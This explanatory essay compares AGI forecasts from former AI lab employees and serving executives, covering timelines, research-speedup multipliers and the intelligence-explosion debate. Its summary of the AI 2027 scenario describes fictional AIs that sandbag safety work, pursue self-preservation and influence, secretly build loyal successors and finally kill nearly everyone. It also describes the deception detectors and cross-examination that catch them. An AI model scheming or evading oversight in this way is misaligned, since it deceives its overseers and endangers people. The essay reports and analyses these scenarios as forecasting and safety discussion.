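# AGI forecasts by former AI lab employees and by serving AI lab executives: how they differ and why

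## Who wrote these forecasts, and what was each meant to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do, though some writers set a higher standard than others. Since 2024, several current and former employees of leading AI companies have published long texts on when AGI might arrive and what would follow. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote theirs after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote as serving executives.

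These texts belong to different genres, and their authors do not divide neatly into alarmed people who left the labs and hopeful people who stayed. The texts from 2024 and 2025 still read roughly like an argument between those two groups. That description fits late 2026 badly, because by then Amodei and Altman were both calling for limits on AI development.

### The terms

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), says he dislikes the term AGI and writes of *powerful AI* instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, has every tool a person has when working at a computer, and can finish tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own. It has no body, but it can control robots or laboratory equipment remotely. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country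 of geniuses in a datacenter", and a few million copies would outnumber the researchers of almost any real country.

*Superintelligence* usually means something more capable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, defines it as AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The boundary with powerful AI is blurry, because powerful AI as Amodei describes it would already beat the most capable humans at anything they can do through a computer. Two authors can therefore give different dates and still agree about what the machines will be able to do.

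*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which in turn speeds up that research. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman described the tools then helping researchers as only a "larval version" of it. Fifteen months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement itself was starting to happen across the industry.

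*Alignment* usually means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Altman defines it more strictly, as a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their own longer-term wishes. Such a feed may do exactly what its developers intended, so it could meet the usual definition of alignment but not Altman's.

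### The authors

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. He left in the spring of 2024 and published *Situational Awareness* that June. By then he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he still had a financial stake in the technology after leaving OpenAI.

Kokotajlo was a researcher in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 to 2024, according to doc.surf's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he now directs, describes his work there as scenario planning. In August 2021, before joining OpenAI, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast in story form in which he anticipated, among other things, export controls on AI chips.

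*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a short biography of each of its five authors, and only Kokotajlo's includes a job at a leading AI company. Thomas Larsen founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Lifland is a competitive forecaster. Romeo Dean was finishing his degrees at Harvard, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who volunteered to make the prose engaging. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative. Lifland himself wrote the first draft, in early 2024.

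The label "former insider" fits the sequel, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, even more loosely. Larsen is the lead author, and Kokotajlo is one of the six authors. The two newcomers are Brendan Halstead, who is completing a mathematics degree at MIT, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The project also had some connection to the industry's money, since Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists among the team Jonas Vollmer, a venture capitalist whose firm made an early investment in Anthropic.

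Amodei belongs to both groups, since he is a serving executive and a former OpenAI employee. He trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, as he recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he became vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the introduction in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Like Kokotajlo, he now publishes forecasts from outside OpenAI, but after leaving, he co-founded a competitor. His stated reason was that a careful company at the front of the field could pull the others towards safer practice.

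Altman is easier to classify as a serving executive because he has led OpenAI throughout the period. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the company's *People must remain in control of the future* with him.

All this limits what comparing the groups can show about the effect of employment. Kokotajlo and Amodei both left the same company. Comparing *AI 2040* with Amodei's essays means comparing a team of mostly nonprofit researchers, who may never have had a lab's interests, with a chief executive.

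### The texts

Amodei has written the most. In January 2026, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the dangers he had mostly left out of his 2024 essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the new essay a sequel, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought its remedies were more worth reading than its warnings. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the first of three essays about government, that legislation was at least a year behind the technology. Altman's posts are much shorter, and two of them, *The Intelligence Age* and *Reflections*, predate *AI 2027*.

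| Date | Text | Author and post | Length | Genre | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner, left OpenAI in 2024 | 165 pages | Argued forecast with policy advice | Tell outsiders what a few hundred insiders expect |
| Sept 2024 | *The Intelligence Age* | Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Short blog post | Vision | None stated |
| Oct 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | About 15,000 words | Best case | Sketch the world if everything goes right |
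| Jan 2025 | *Reflections* | Altman, as above | Short blog post | Memoir with company aims | Share personal thoughts on OpenAI's path so far |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues; Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 | About 70 pages, five supplements | Scenario forecast | Predictive accuracy |
| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | Altman, as above | About 2,000 words | Vision | None stated |
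| Jan 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Amodei, as above | 20,000 words | Warning with remedies | Confront and overcome the risks |
| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Amodei, as above | About 6,000 words | Policy proposal | Close the gap between AI and legislation |
| July 2026 | *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project; six authors, Kokotajlo among them | Long scenario, 17 supplements | Recommendation in story form | Communicate and stress-test a plan |
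| Sept 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Amodei, as above | Several thousand words | Policy proposal | Slow capability gains so that safety work keeps up |
| Nov 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Amodei, as above | Several thousand words | Policy proposal | Outline legislation on five principles |
| Nov 2026 | *People must remain in control of the future* | Altman and Brockman, for OpenAI | Company blog post | Policy proposal | Offer a starting point for shared safety standards |

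### Best guess, best case and recommendation

*AI 2027* began as a kind of reply to the executives. Kokotajlo and colleagues open by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. They quote what Altman wrote about superintelligence in *Reflections*, ask what it might look like, and give their best guess as a scenario forecast, a dated story of one possible future that readers can later compare with events. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

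Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted its best-guess story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, though every added detail makes the whole less likely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story end up with. But a story that always picks the likeliest event at each step will leave out surprises. If something wild has a 3% chance of happening each month, as Lifland supposed, such a story will never include it, even though the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thought that, if anything, the team had included too few surprises.

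In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027, the year in the title, had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians, the years by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is later than the mode when they think AGI could arrive much later than the most likely year but not much earlier. The team aimed for predictive accuracy, but the story's dates also partly reflect when drafting began. The timeline matched Kokotajlo's median at that point. His median had moved later by publication, but Lifland said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a great deal of work.

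*AI 2027* also has two endings. The authors thought the "race" ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone, was more likely. They wrote the "slowdown" ending to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming surer of disaster than they were. They tried to write a good ending that did not depend on a few months' delay being enough, but could not make one seem realistic.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say in the post that launched *AI 2040* that it describes what should happen, not what will. In its story, governments manage to delay superintelligence until 2040; without their intervention it would have arrived in 2030. The change of title from *AI 2027* therefore doesn't mean that the team moved its forecast back by 13 years. The team recommends the plan in *AI 2040*, but the effects it describes are a prediction of what would happen if the plan were adopted.

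They chose a story because they think most AI policy proposals fall apart once someone tries to write out, step by step, a world in which they work. Larsen (2026) complains in *Plan A* that rival plans, including *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's June essay, are abstract enough to suit many futures, which hides their difficulties. He has a point, but a plan worked out inside one story may need a good deal of rework if events take another course.

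In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei sets aside the question of when powerful AI will come. He assumes that it comes reasonably soon and that things go well, and asks what the following five to ten years could bring in areas such as health and poverty. He means the predictions seriously, but he doesn't say how likely things are to go well, so even someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 70% could agree with them. Quoting the essay as his overall forecast ignores these assumptions and his explanation of why he usually talks about risks instead. One reason he gives is that AI companies praising AI can sound like propagandists.

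Altman's earlier posts are harder to classify because he does not say what kind of text they are. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicts that 2026 will "likely" bring systems capable of novel insights, hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now would look "very fake" to people today, and recommends solving alignment before spreading superintelligence widely. His tone barely changes between these statements, so readers have to separate the forecasts from the hopes sentence by sentence.

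In 2026 the executives' texts became proposals, often with company commitments attached. Anthropic released draft legislation alongside the June essay and promised money to support it. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access similar to an employee's. In its 30 November post, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but it did not say where the first limit should be, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

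Texts like these serve corporate purposes as well as intellectual ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reads Amodei's September essay as one more manifesto from a technology executive, and notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's position is a good reason to scrutinise which rules Amodei favours, but it is weak evidence about whether the forecasts behind them are accurate. The former insiders also wanted to persuade people. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario appealed partly because it feels more pressing than an abstract argument.

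*Machines of Loving Grace* can fairly be compared with the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, since both are premised on things turning out well. *AI 2040* can fairly be compared with the proposals that Amodei and Altman published between June and November 2026. The main story of *AI 2027* has no real counterpart, because neither Amodei nor Altman has published a dated, step-by-step account of what he thinks will most likely happen.

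## What future does each group describe, and what drives it?

In their 2024 and 2025 forecasts, former insiders and serving executives both expected AI to speed up research, including research on AI itself, and expected most other changes to follow from that. Part of their apparent disagreement comes from writing about different settings. Kokotajlo and colleagues write mostly about one AI company and the government offices that deal with it, Amodei about laboratories and clinics, and Altman about ordinary life.

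### *AI 2027*: from coding agents to automated research

Kokotajlo and colleagues build their story around OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, AI agents look impressive in demonstrations but often bungle ordinary work. OpenBrain trains its next models mainly to help with AI research, because automating more of its own research lets it pull away from its American and Chinese rivals faster. The first of these models, Agent-1, codes well but does badly at long tasks. By early 2026, it makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster.

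*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, expresses such gains as an *AI R&D progress multiplier*. The multiplier is N if the leading company makes as much progress in one week with AI helping its research as it would in N weeks without that help. At a multiplier of 10, a year of algorithmic progress takes a little over five weeks (52 ÷ 10).

The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the authors think account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace. So a multiplier of 10 makes AI improve only about five times faster overall.

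A high multiplier may not last long, either. Suppose that with human researchers, the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have reached physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

In the story the multiplier goes from 1.5 to 50 in under two years:

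| Date in *AI 2027* | AI's part in the research | Multiplier | Time for a year's algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps human researchers | 1.5 | 35 weeks |
| January 2027 | Each researcher manages a team of Agent-2 copies | 3 | 17 weeks |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 does all the coding | 4 | 13 weeks |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers no longer contribute | 10 | 5 weeks |
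| August 2027 | AIs dominate the research | 25 | 2 weeks |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at it than any human | 50 | 1 week |

Agent-3's abilities come from two improvements that OpenBrain makes with the help of thousands of copies of Agent-2. One lets a model carry its reasoning forward as long lists of numbers, which hold far more information than words but which people can't read. The other is a repeated training cycle in which a model uses a great deal of computing on each problem and a successor learns to reach the same answers with less. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

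All this labour only quadruples the pace of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding is about 100 times faster at this stage, but researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. If coding took up half of their time, making it 100 times faster would speed up research overall by a factor of only about 1.98, or 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100). They settle on a multiplier of 5 for an AI that can do any coding job in AI research, partly because they expect nearly free coding to let a company divide its chips among projects more flexibly. The bigger multipliers come later, when AI also chooses the experiments.

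To estimate how long the later stages last, they ask how many years each would take people working without AI and with no extra computing power, then adjust for the speedup from AI. Their median for getting from the superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can do the best human researcher's job faster and more cheaply, is four years of human work, with a 15% chance that no gap exists. Getting from there to an AI vastly better than any human researcher takes another 19 years of human work, and reaching superintelligence takes 95 more. With the speedup, they expect this century-plus of work to take about a year. The 19-year stage, for example, would take about nine months if AI made research 25 times faster and about four weeks if it made research 250 times faster. The speedup rises from 25 to 250 during that stage, and the median dates for its start and end are four months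 apart.

### The branch point and the two endings

Agent-4 does not share OpenBrain's goals. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks but could reliably reward honesty only where a grader could check the answer. AI 2027 summarizes the collective goals of Agent-4's copies as advancing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. OpenBrain has Agent-4 work on its successor, which Agent-4 tries to make loyal to itself.

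OpenBrain's researchers find only indirect evidence of this. Agent-4 does better at some safety work when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been holding back. Detectors trained to recognise thoughts of deception also keep going off, though they sometimes give false alarms. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, who must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind.

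In Kokotajlo and colleagues' race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which is better at office politics than any group of people and soon advises most senior officials. China's leader, frightened by his experts' warnings, offers large concessions for a pause, but the Americans refuse because they are winning. Both countries then build robot factories and weapons on the advice of their AIs. In 2029 they sign a peace treaty that replaces the two AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves its predecessors' goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 runs short of room for factories and solar panels and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

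In the slowdown ending, the same 6–4 vote goes the other way. The researchers cut off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, isolate older versions of the model and question each about the same past work. Unable to agree on a story, the copies contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is slower, with a multiplier of 20 compared with the 70 that Agent-4 had reached. The President compensates by transferring rival companies' chips to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%.

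A series of better-aligned successors reaches superintelligence in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. The American and Chinese AIs again negotiate a treaty behind the scenes, but this time the American one tells its owners the truth. Cures and a basic income follow, and eventually a world government under American control. The committee, now ten to twenty executives and officials, still controls the AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues think its members could plausibly give up this power or keep it for good.

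The hopeful ending depends on OpenBrain having a large enough lead to stay ahead despite a delay, and on a government willing to give it everyone else's chips. In the real industry, however, several companies were close to the front by the start of 2026. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) rewrites the story with two competitors only a month behind OpenBrain.

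Closer competition makes it harder for any one company to stop, so the change arguably strengthens *AI 2027*'s point about racing. The companies seem to have accepted that point. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules with a way to verify a slowdown, because no company could credibly slow down alone. Asking for such rules is easier than slowing down. In *AI 2027*, only the trailing companies ask for regulation, in July 2027, and they fail because OpenBrain has the President's support. Kokotajlo and colleagues described the pressure to race well but did not foresee that the leading companies would ask for rules, a year before the trailing companies do in the scenario.

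### *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner had made a similar forecast ten months before *AI 2027*, with more argument and less narrative. He estimated that the computing power used in training and the efficiency of algorithms were each roughly tripling every year (about half an order of magnitude). He added the gains from giving chatbots tools, memory and time to think, and projected from these trends that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies would then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, a multiplier of at least 10 in the terms of *AI 2027*. He expected the US government to recognise the military stakes and take charge through a national project, as it did with the atomic bomb. He accepted that computing power cannot keep tripling for long, because the money and electricity run out, so he expected AGI either within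 the decade, while spending could still grow, or much later. This does not settle whether these trends measure progress towards AGI, since a model can improve steadily on tests without becoming able to run a research programme.

### *Machines of Loving Grace*: how much does intelligence help?

Amodei's October 2024 essay starts from roughly the level of AI that *AI 2027* reaches in June 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues use Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for OpenBrain's position that month. In their scenario, superintelligence arrives six months later. Amodei describes what the geniuses could do in the five to ten years after the same point.

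Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. To find a position in between, he borrows the concept of marginal returns from economics. If an air force is short of planes, for example, the marginal return to more pilots is low. He applies this to intelligence by asking how much faster a given task would go if the people or machines doing it were smarter, and what they would run short of.

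He suggests five things that could run short or get in the way:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists already have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and a far more intelligent forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
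- **Constraints from people.** Laws on clinical trials, habits and the behaviour of governments all slow things down, and an aligned AI would respect them.
- **Physical laws.** A chip can hold only so many transistors, and computation needs some minimum of energy.

Amodei expects these limits to dominate at first and AI to get around many of them later. An AI might, for instance, invent a laboratory method that replaces a slow experiment on animals.

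He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a few major discoveries, about one a year. They are often tools for measuring or altering living things, such as gene sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. These discoveries seem to depend on talent more than on money or time. The same scientists often make several of them, and many could have come much sooner. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it.

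Most such discoveries do not depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses that this would make the discoveries at least ten times as frequent. At that rate, five to ten years would bring the 50 to 100 years of progress in his headline forecast. He is open to a thousand years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in a single year. More researchers can run more experiments at the same time, but they can't make a mouse age faster, and some experiments have to come before others.

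Amodei argues that clinical trials, which seem the most likely obstacle to this future, are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so regulators need large studies to detect any benefit. Treatments that work very well are approved sooner, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID were, in nine months. His argument is strong for infectious disease, where he expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections, and fairly strong for cancer, where he thinks cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more.

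It works less well for his forecast that human lifespan could double to about 150, because nobody can observe within ten years that a treatment lets people live that long. Amodei acknowledges this and says researchers would need reliable biomarkers, meaning measurements that quickly show whether a treatment is slowing ageing. But they would first have to show that the biomarkers predict how long people live. Short-lived animals could help, though a marker that works in mice may not work in people.

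None of these limits clearly contradicts *AI 2027* on AI research. Experiments on models run in data centres, need no patients or animals, and produce their own data. The main shortage is of chips, which Kokotajlo and colleagues already account for. The two texts differ on medicine, but less than their reputations suggest. *AI 2027* describes cures for most diseases by late 2029, about two and a half years after the country of geniuses appears, while Amodei allows five to ten years.

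### *The Gentle Singularity*: why would it be gentle?

In June 2025, Altman described several self-reinforcing processes. AI helps researchers find better algorithms and perhaps new kinds of computer hardware, which produce better AI. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres. If people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots might mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots and chips.

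Altman expects intelligence and energy, which he calls the fundamental limits on human progress so far, to become cheap as a result. Once machines build the data centres, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of the electricity it uses. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 29,000 queries. He says that with abundant intelligence and energy, and "good governance", people could in theory have anything else.

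Altman considers research speedups comparable to the one in *AI 2027*. He asks what would happen if AI allowed a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, which would be 10 or 120 times the normal speed. OpenBrain's multiplier in September 2027 lies between the two. Altman presents both speeds as hypotheticals and doesn't say which he expects. His robots also resemble those in *AI 2027*, where AIs convert car factories to make robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that a fully robotic economy could double in about a year.

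Altman expects the singularity to be gentle because people get used to each advance. They marvelled when AI could write a beautiful paragraph and soon wondered when it would write a novel. He says exponential progress always seems vertical looking ahead and flat looking back. He concedes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects people to find new work, as they did after the industrial revolution, and the world to be rich enough to afford new policies.

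This is true of a curve that doubles at regular intervals, because every year brings the same proportional change. People who coped last year can expect to cope next year. But if AI shortens the time between doublings, next year brings a bigger proportional change than last year, and having coped so far is much weaker evidence that people will cope later. A decade of research done in a month would be an example. The industrial revolution is also an awkward comparison, because its job changes took generations.

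The best defence of Altman here is Amodei's argument about bottlenecks. Research can advance quickly without schools, shops and hospitals changing as fast, because people, laws and physical equipment slow the use of discoveries. Altman's account may depend on those delays more than he acknowledges.

A harder objection to answer is that people may learn very little from a gentle transition about whether they are still in control. Both endings of *AI 2027* contain almost the same sentence about 2028, in which AIs inside government manage job losses so well that people are "happy to be replaced". In Kokotajlo and colleagues' race ending, poverty ends and people live comfortably for two more years, trusting the AI more with each quiet week, before it kills almost everyone. Altman would presumably answer that his plan puts alignment first, but that works only if someone can tell whether alignment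 has succeeded, and in the race ending nobody can.

### How fast does progress go once AI does the research?

This is the main factual dispute behind the stories, and it was still unresolved in 2026. Former insiders and executives do not fall neatly on opposite sides of it. In a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two researchers said one reason for studying self-improvement was to find out whether to expect an acceleration.

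Better AI researchers improve the software, and better software makes better AI researchers, but the easy ideas run out first. A modest difference in the strength of this feedback loop can determine whether progress explodes or slows down. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Then all the doublings, no matter how many, fit into 12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 months, and progress explodes until it reaches some outside limit. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before, progress keeps slowing down even though AI does all the work.

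*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argued that evidence suggests the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research. The forecast in *AI 2027* depends on this happening.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reached the opposite conclusion in September 2026. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist known for optimism about technology, compares measured progress with *AI 2027*. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If the strength of the loop means the share of each gain that comes back as a further gain, then a loop at a fifth of the required strength turns one unit of progress into 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 units, and a loop at a tenth turns it into about 1.11. The loop would then add about 11% to 25% to progress,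 which is useful but far short of an explosion.

Naam argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, that ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources. Companies may therefore need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also reads OpenAI's data as evidence that the self-improvement loop is weak. Even so, he expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that better data could change his mind.

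The best reply to Naam is that a feedback loop that includes people may provide little evidence about one that doesn't. In *AI 2027*, coding 100 times faster yields a multiplier of only about 5 because human judgement and experiments remain bottlenecks. Its reasoning therefore roughly implies a weak loop before full automation, with large gains once AI removes the human bottleneck. Naam intends his conclusion to cover fully autonomous self-improvement, but he bases it on data from research that people still largely direct.

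This reply makes the explosion hard to see coming, so its defenders can explain away a good deal of contrary evidence. It also depends heavily on research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from superhuman coding to superhuman research would need new science and not just better engineering. Their forecast was also less certain than the story's fast schedule suggests. Even if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

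The team has since moved part of the way towards the sceptics. In its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project became less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. This corrects the early rows of the multiplier table but does not settle the later ones.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* raises another doubt, about waste. It predicts that AI models will become central to developing new models, but with growing friction, because the more agents and computing power a company adds, the more repetition and loss it gets. Kokotajlo and colleagues already assume a great deal of loss. In their scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person, amount to 15 million researchers at human speed, yet together they make algorithmic progress only 50 times faster. The disagreement is about whether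 even a 50-fold speedup is too high an estimate.

There is also a mathematical limit on how explosive growth can be. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper published by the research group Forethought, links this limit to the time it takes to go once round the loop. Growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if that time falls rapidly towards zero. In the example above, the twentieth doubling would have to take about five days. This condition is hard to meet because companies need time to train, test and deploy a model.

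But *AI 2027* needs only roughly a century of human research in a year, followed by diminishing returns, rather than unlimited growth. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Kokotajlo and colleagues also address timing. In their scenario, OpenBrain stops starting giant training runs in June 2027 and updates its model almost continuously.

The evidence up to September 2026 favors Naam's account of how the loop was working at that time. His forecast of what happens after full automation is weaker, because there was no direct evidence about it. Amodei said that same month that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. This does not conflict with Naam, who also says that AI is already helping to improve itself, though the two could still disagree about how strong the loop is. The host of the blog that published Naam's article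 called himself agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He doubted that it matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most respects soon even without one.

### Who stays in charge?

A parliament or a regulator can do more with ten years than with ten months. In *AI 2027* most institutions never get the chance to act. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public and tells only a few dozen American officials what it can do. It has promised to show new models to the British government's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only release to outside customers as deployment, so the institute sees nothing. Congress finds out about Agent-4 from a newspaper. Even in the slowdown ending, the Vice President argues during the 2028 election campaign that Congress would be too slow to control the AI.

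The same slowness has the opposite effect in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where clinical-trial rules, habits and governments hold back the use of new discoveries, which is partly why Amodei expects change to take years instead of weeks. Both descriptions can be accurate because they concern different decisions. A new drug needs a regulator's approval before patients can take it, but in 2024 and 2025 an American company did not need comparable permission to use a new model in its own research. Amodei also assumes an aligned AI that respects human rules, while Kokotajlo and colleagues centre their plot on the failure of that assumption.

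Altman's forecast depends on institutions that he does not describe. He expects society to adapt, and wants superintelligence spread widely enough that no person, company or country has too much of it. He does not say in his post who would enforce this against a company or government that preferred to keep its advantage. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, such a group has the advantage, and it keeps the 2028 election fair because enough of its members choose to.

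*AI 2027* may dismiss institutions too quickly. In its plot, the whistleblower's leak, the newspaper story and the public anger that follows push the Oversight Committee into the slowdown. But ten people cast the deciding votes, and changing one or two of those votes changes the outcome for everyone else. The scenario warns that few institutions might still have any influence by the time they act, more than it predicts that institutions will fail.

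In 2026 both groups gave institutions a larger role in their forecasts. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* keeps the description of powerful AI from his earlier essay and uses it to set out dangers that governments and companies would have to control. He thinks the same machines that might cure most diseases also raise concerns for civilisation. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, describe the decade of delay in *AI 2040* as a period of slower, more transparent development instead of a race. If Naam is right about the loop, governments would get some of that extra time even without adopting the plan.

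## Do former employees expect powerful AI sooner than serving executives do?

For most of the period since 2024, former employees did not expect powerful AI sooner than serving executives did. Amodei's dates in 2024 and 2025 were earlier than Kokotajlo's, and two of OpenAI's founders, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, gave much later dates after leaving the company. In November 2026, Kokotajlo's team moved its forecast up to 2027, a few months earlier than most of the dates executives were then giving.

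The dates are hard to compare because a year can be a forecaster's most likely year, a median, a company's target or the earliest year that seems possible. The milestones also range from an AI that can match an ordinary person to one that beats every expert.

### What the executives predicted

Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer. In February 2025, after the Paris AI summit, he wrote that a "country of geniuses", his phrase for powerful AI, might exist by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly exist by 2030. A month later Anthropic told the White House, without a "could" or "might", that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

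In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He came closest to giving a median the next month, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He was about 90% confident that a "country of geniuses", his phrase for powerful AI, would arrive within ten years. He also had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three years, which means it would arrive between early 2027 and early 2029.

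So the early end of Amodei's range moved by about a year in the sixteen months after his first essay. That is a small slip, but a forecaster can keep postponing an "as early as" date without ever being wrong. Anthropic's statement to the White House is easier to check, and its deadline falls in early 2027.

Altman has given separate timelines for superintelligence and AGI. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

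*The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) makes nearer-term predictions, that AI would produce novel insights in 2026 and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The 2026 prediction came true. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The robot prediction is not due yet, and a fairly modest robot would satisfy it.

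In October 2025 Altman also announced internal goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might fail completely. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had met the intern goal and was keeping the March 2028 date for the researcher. A company may set an ambitious target to motivate its staff, so a target is not a forecast. But OpenAI met the first goal on time, which is some reason to take the second seriously.

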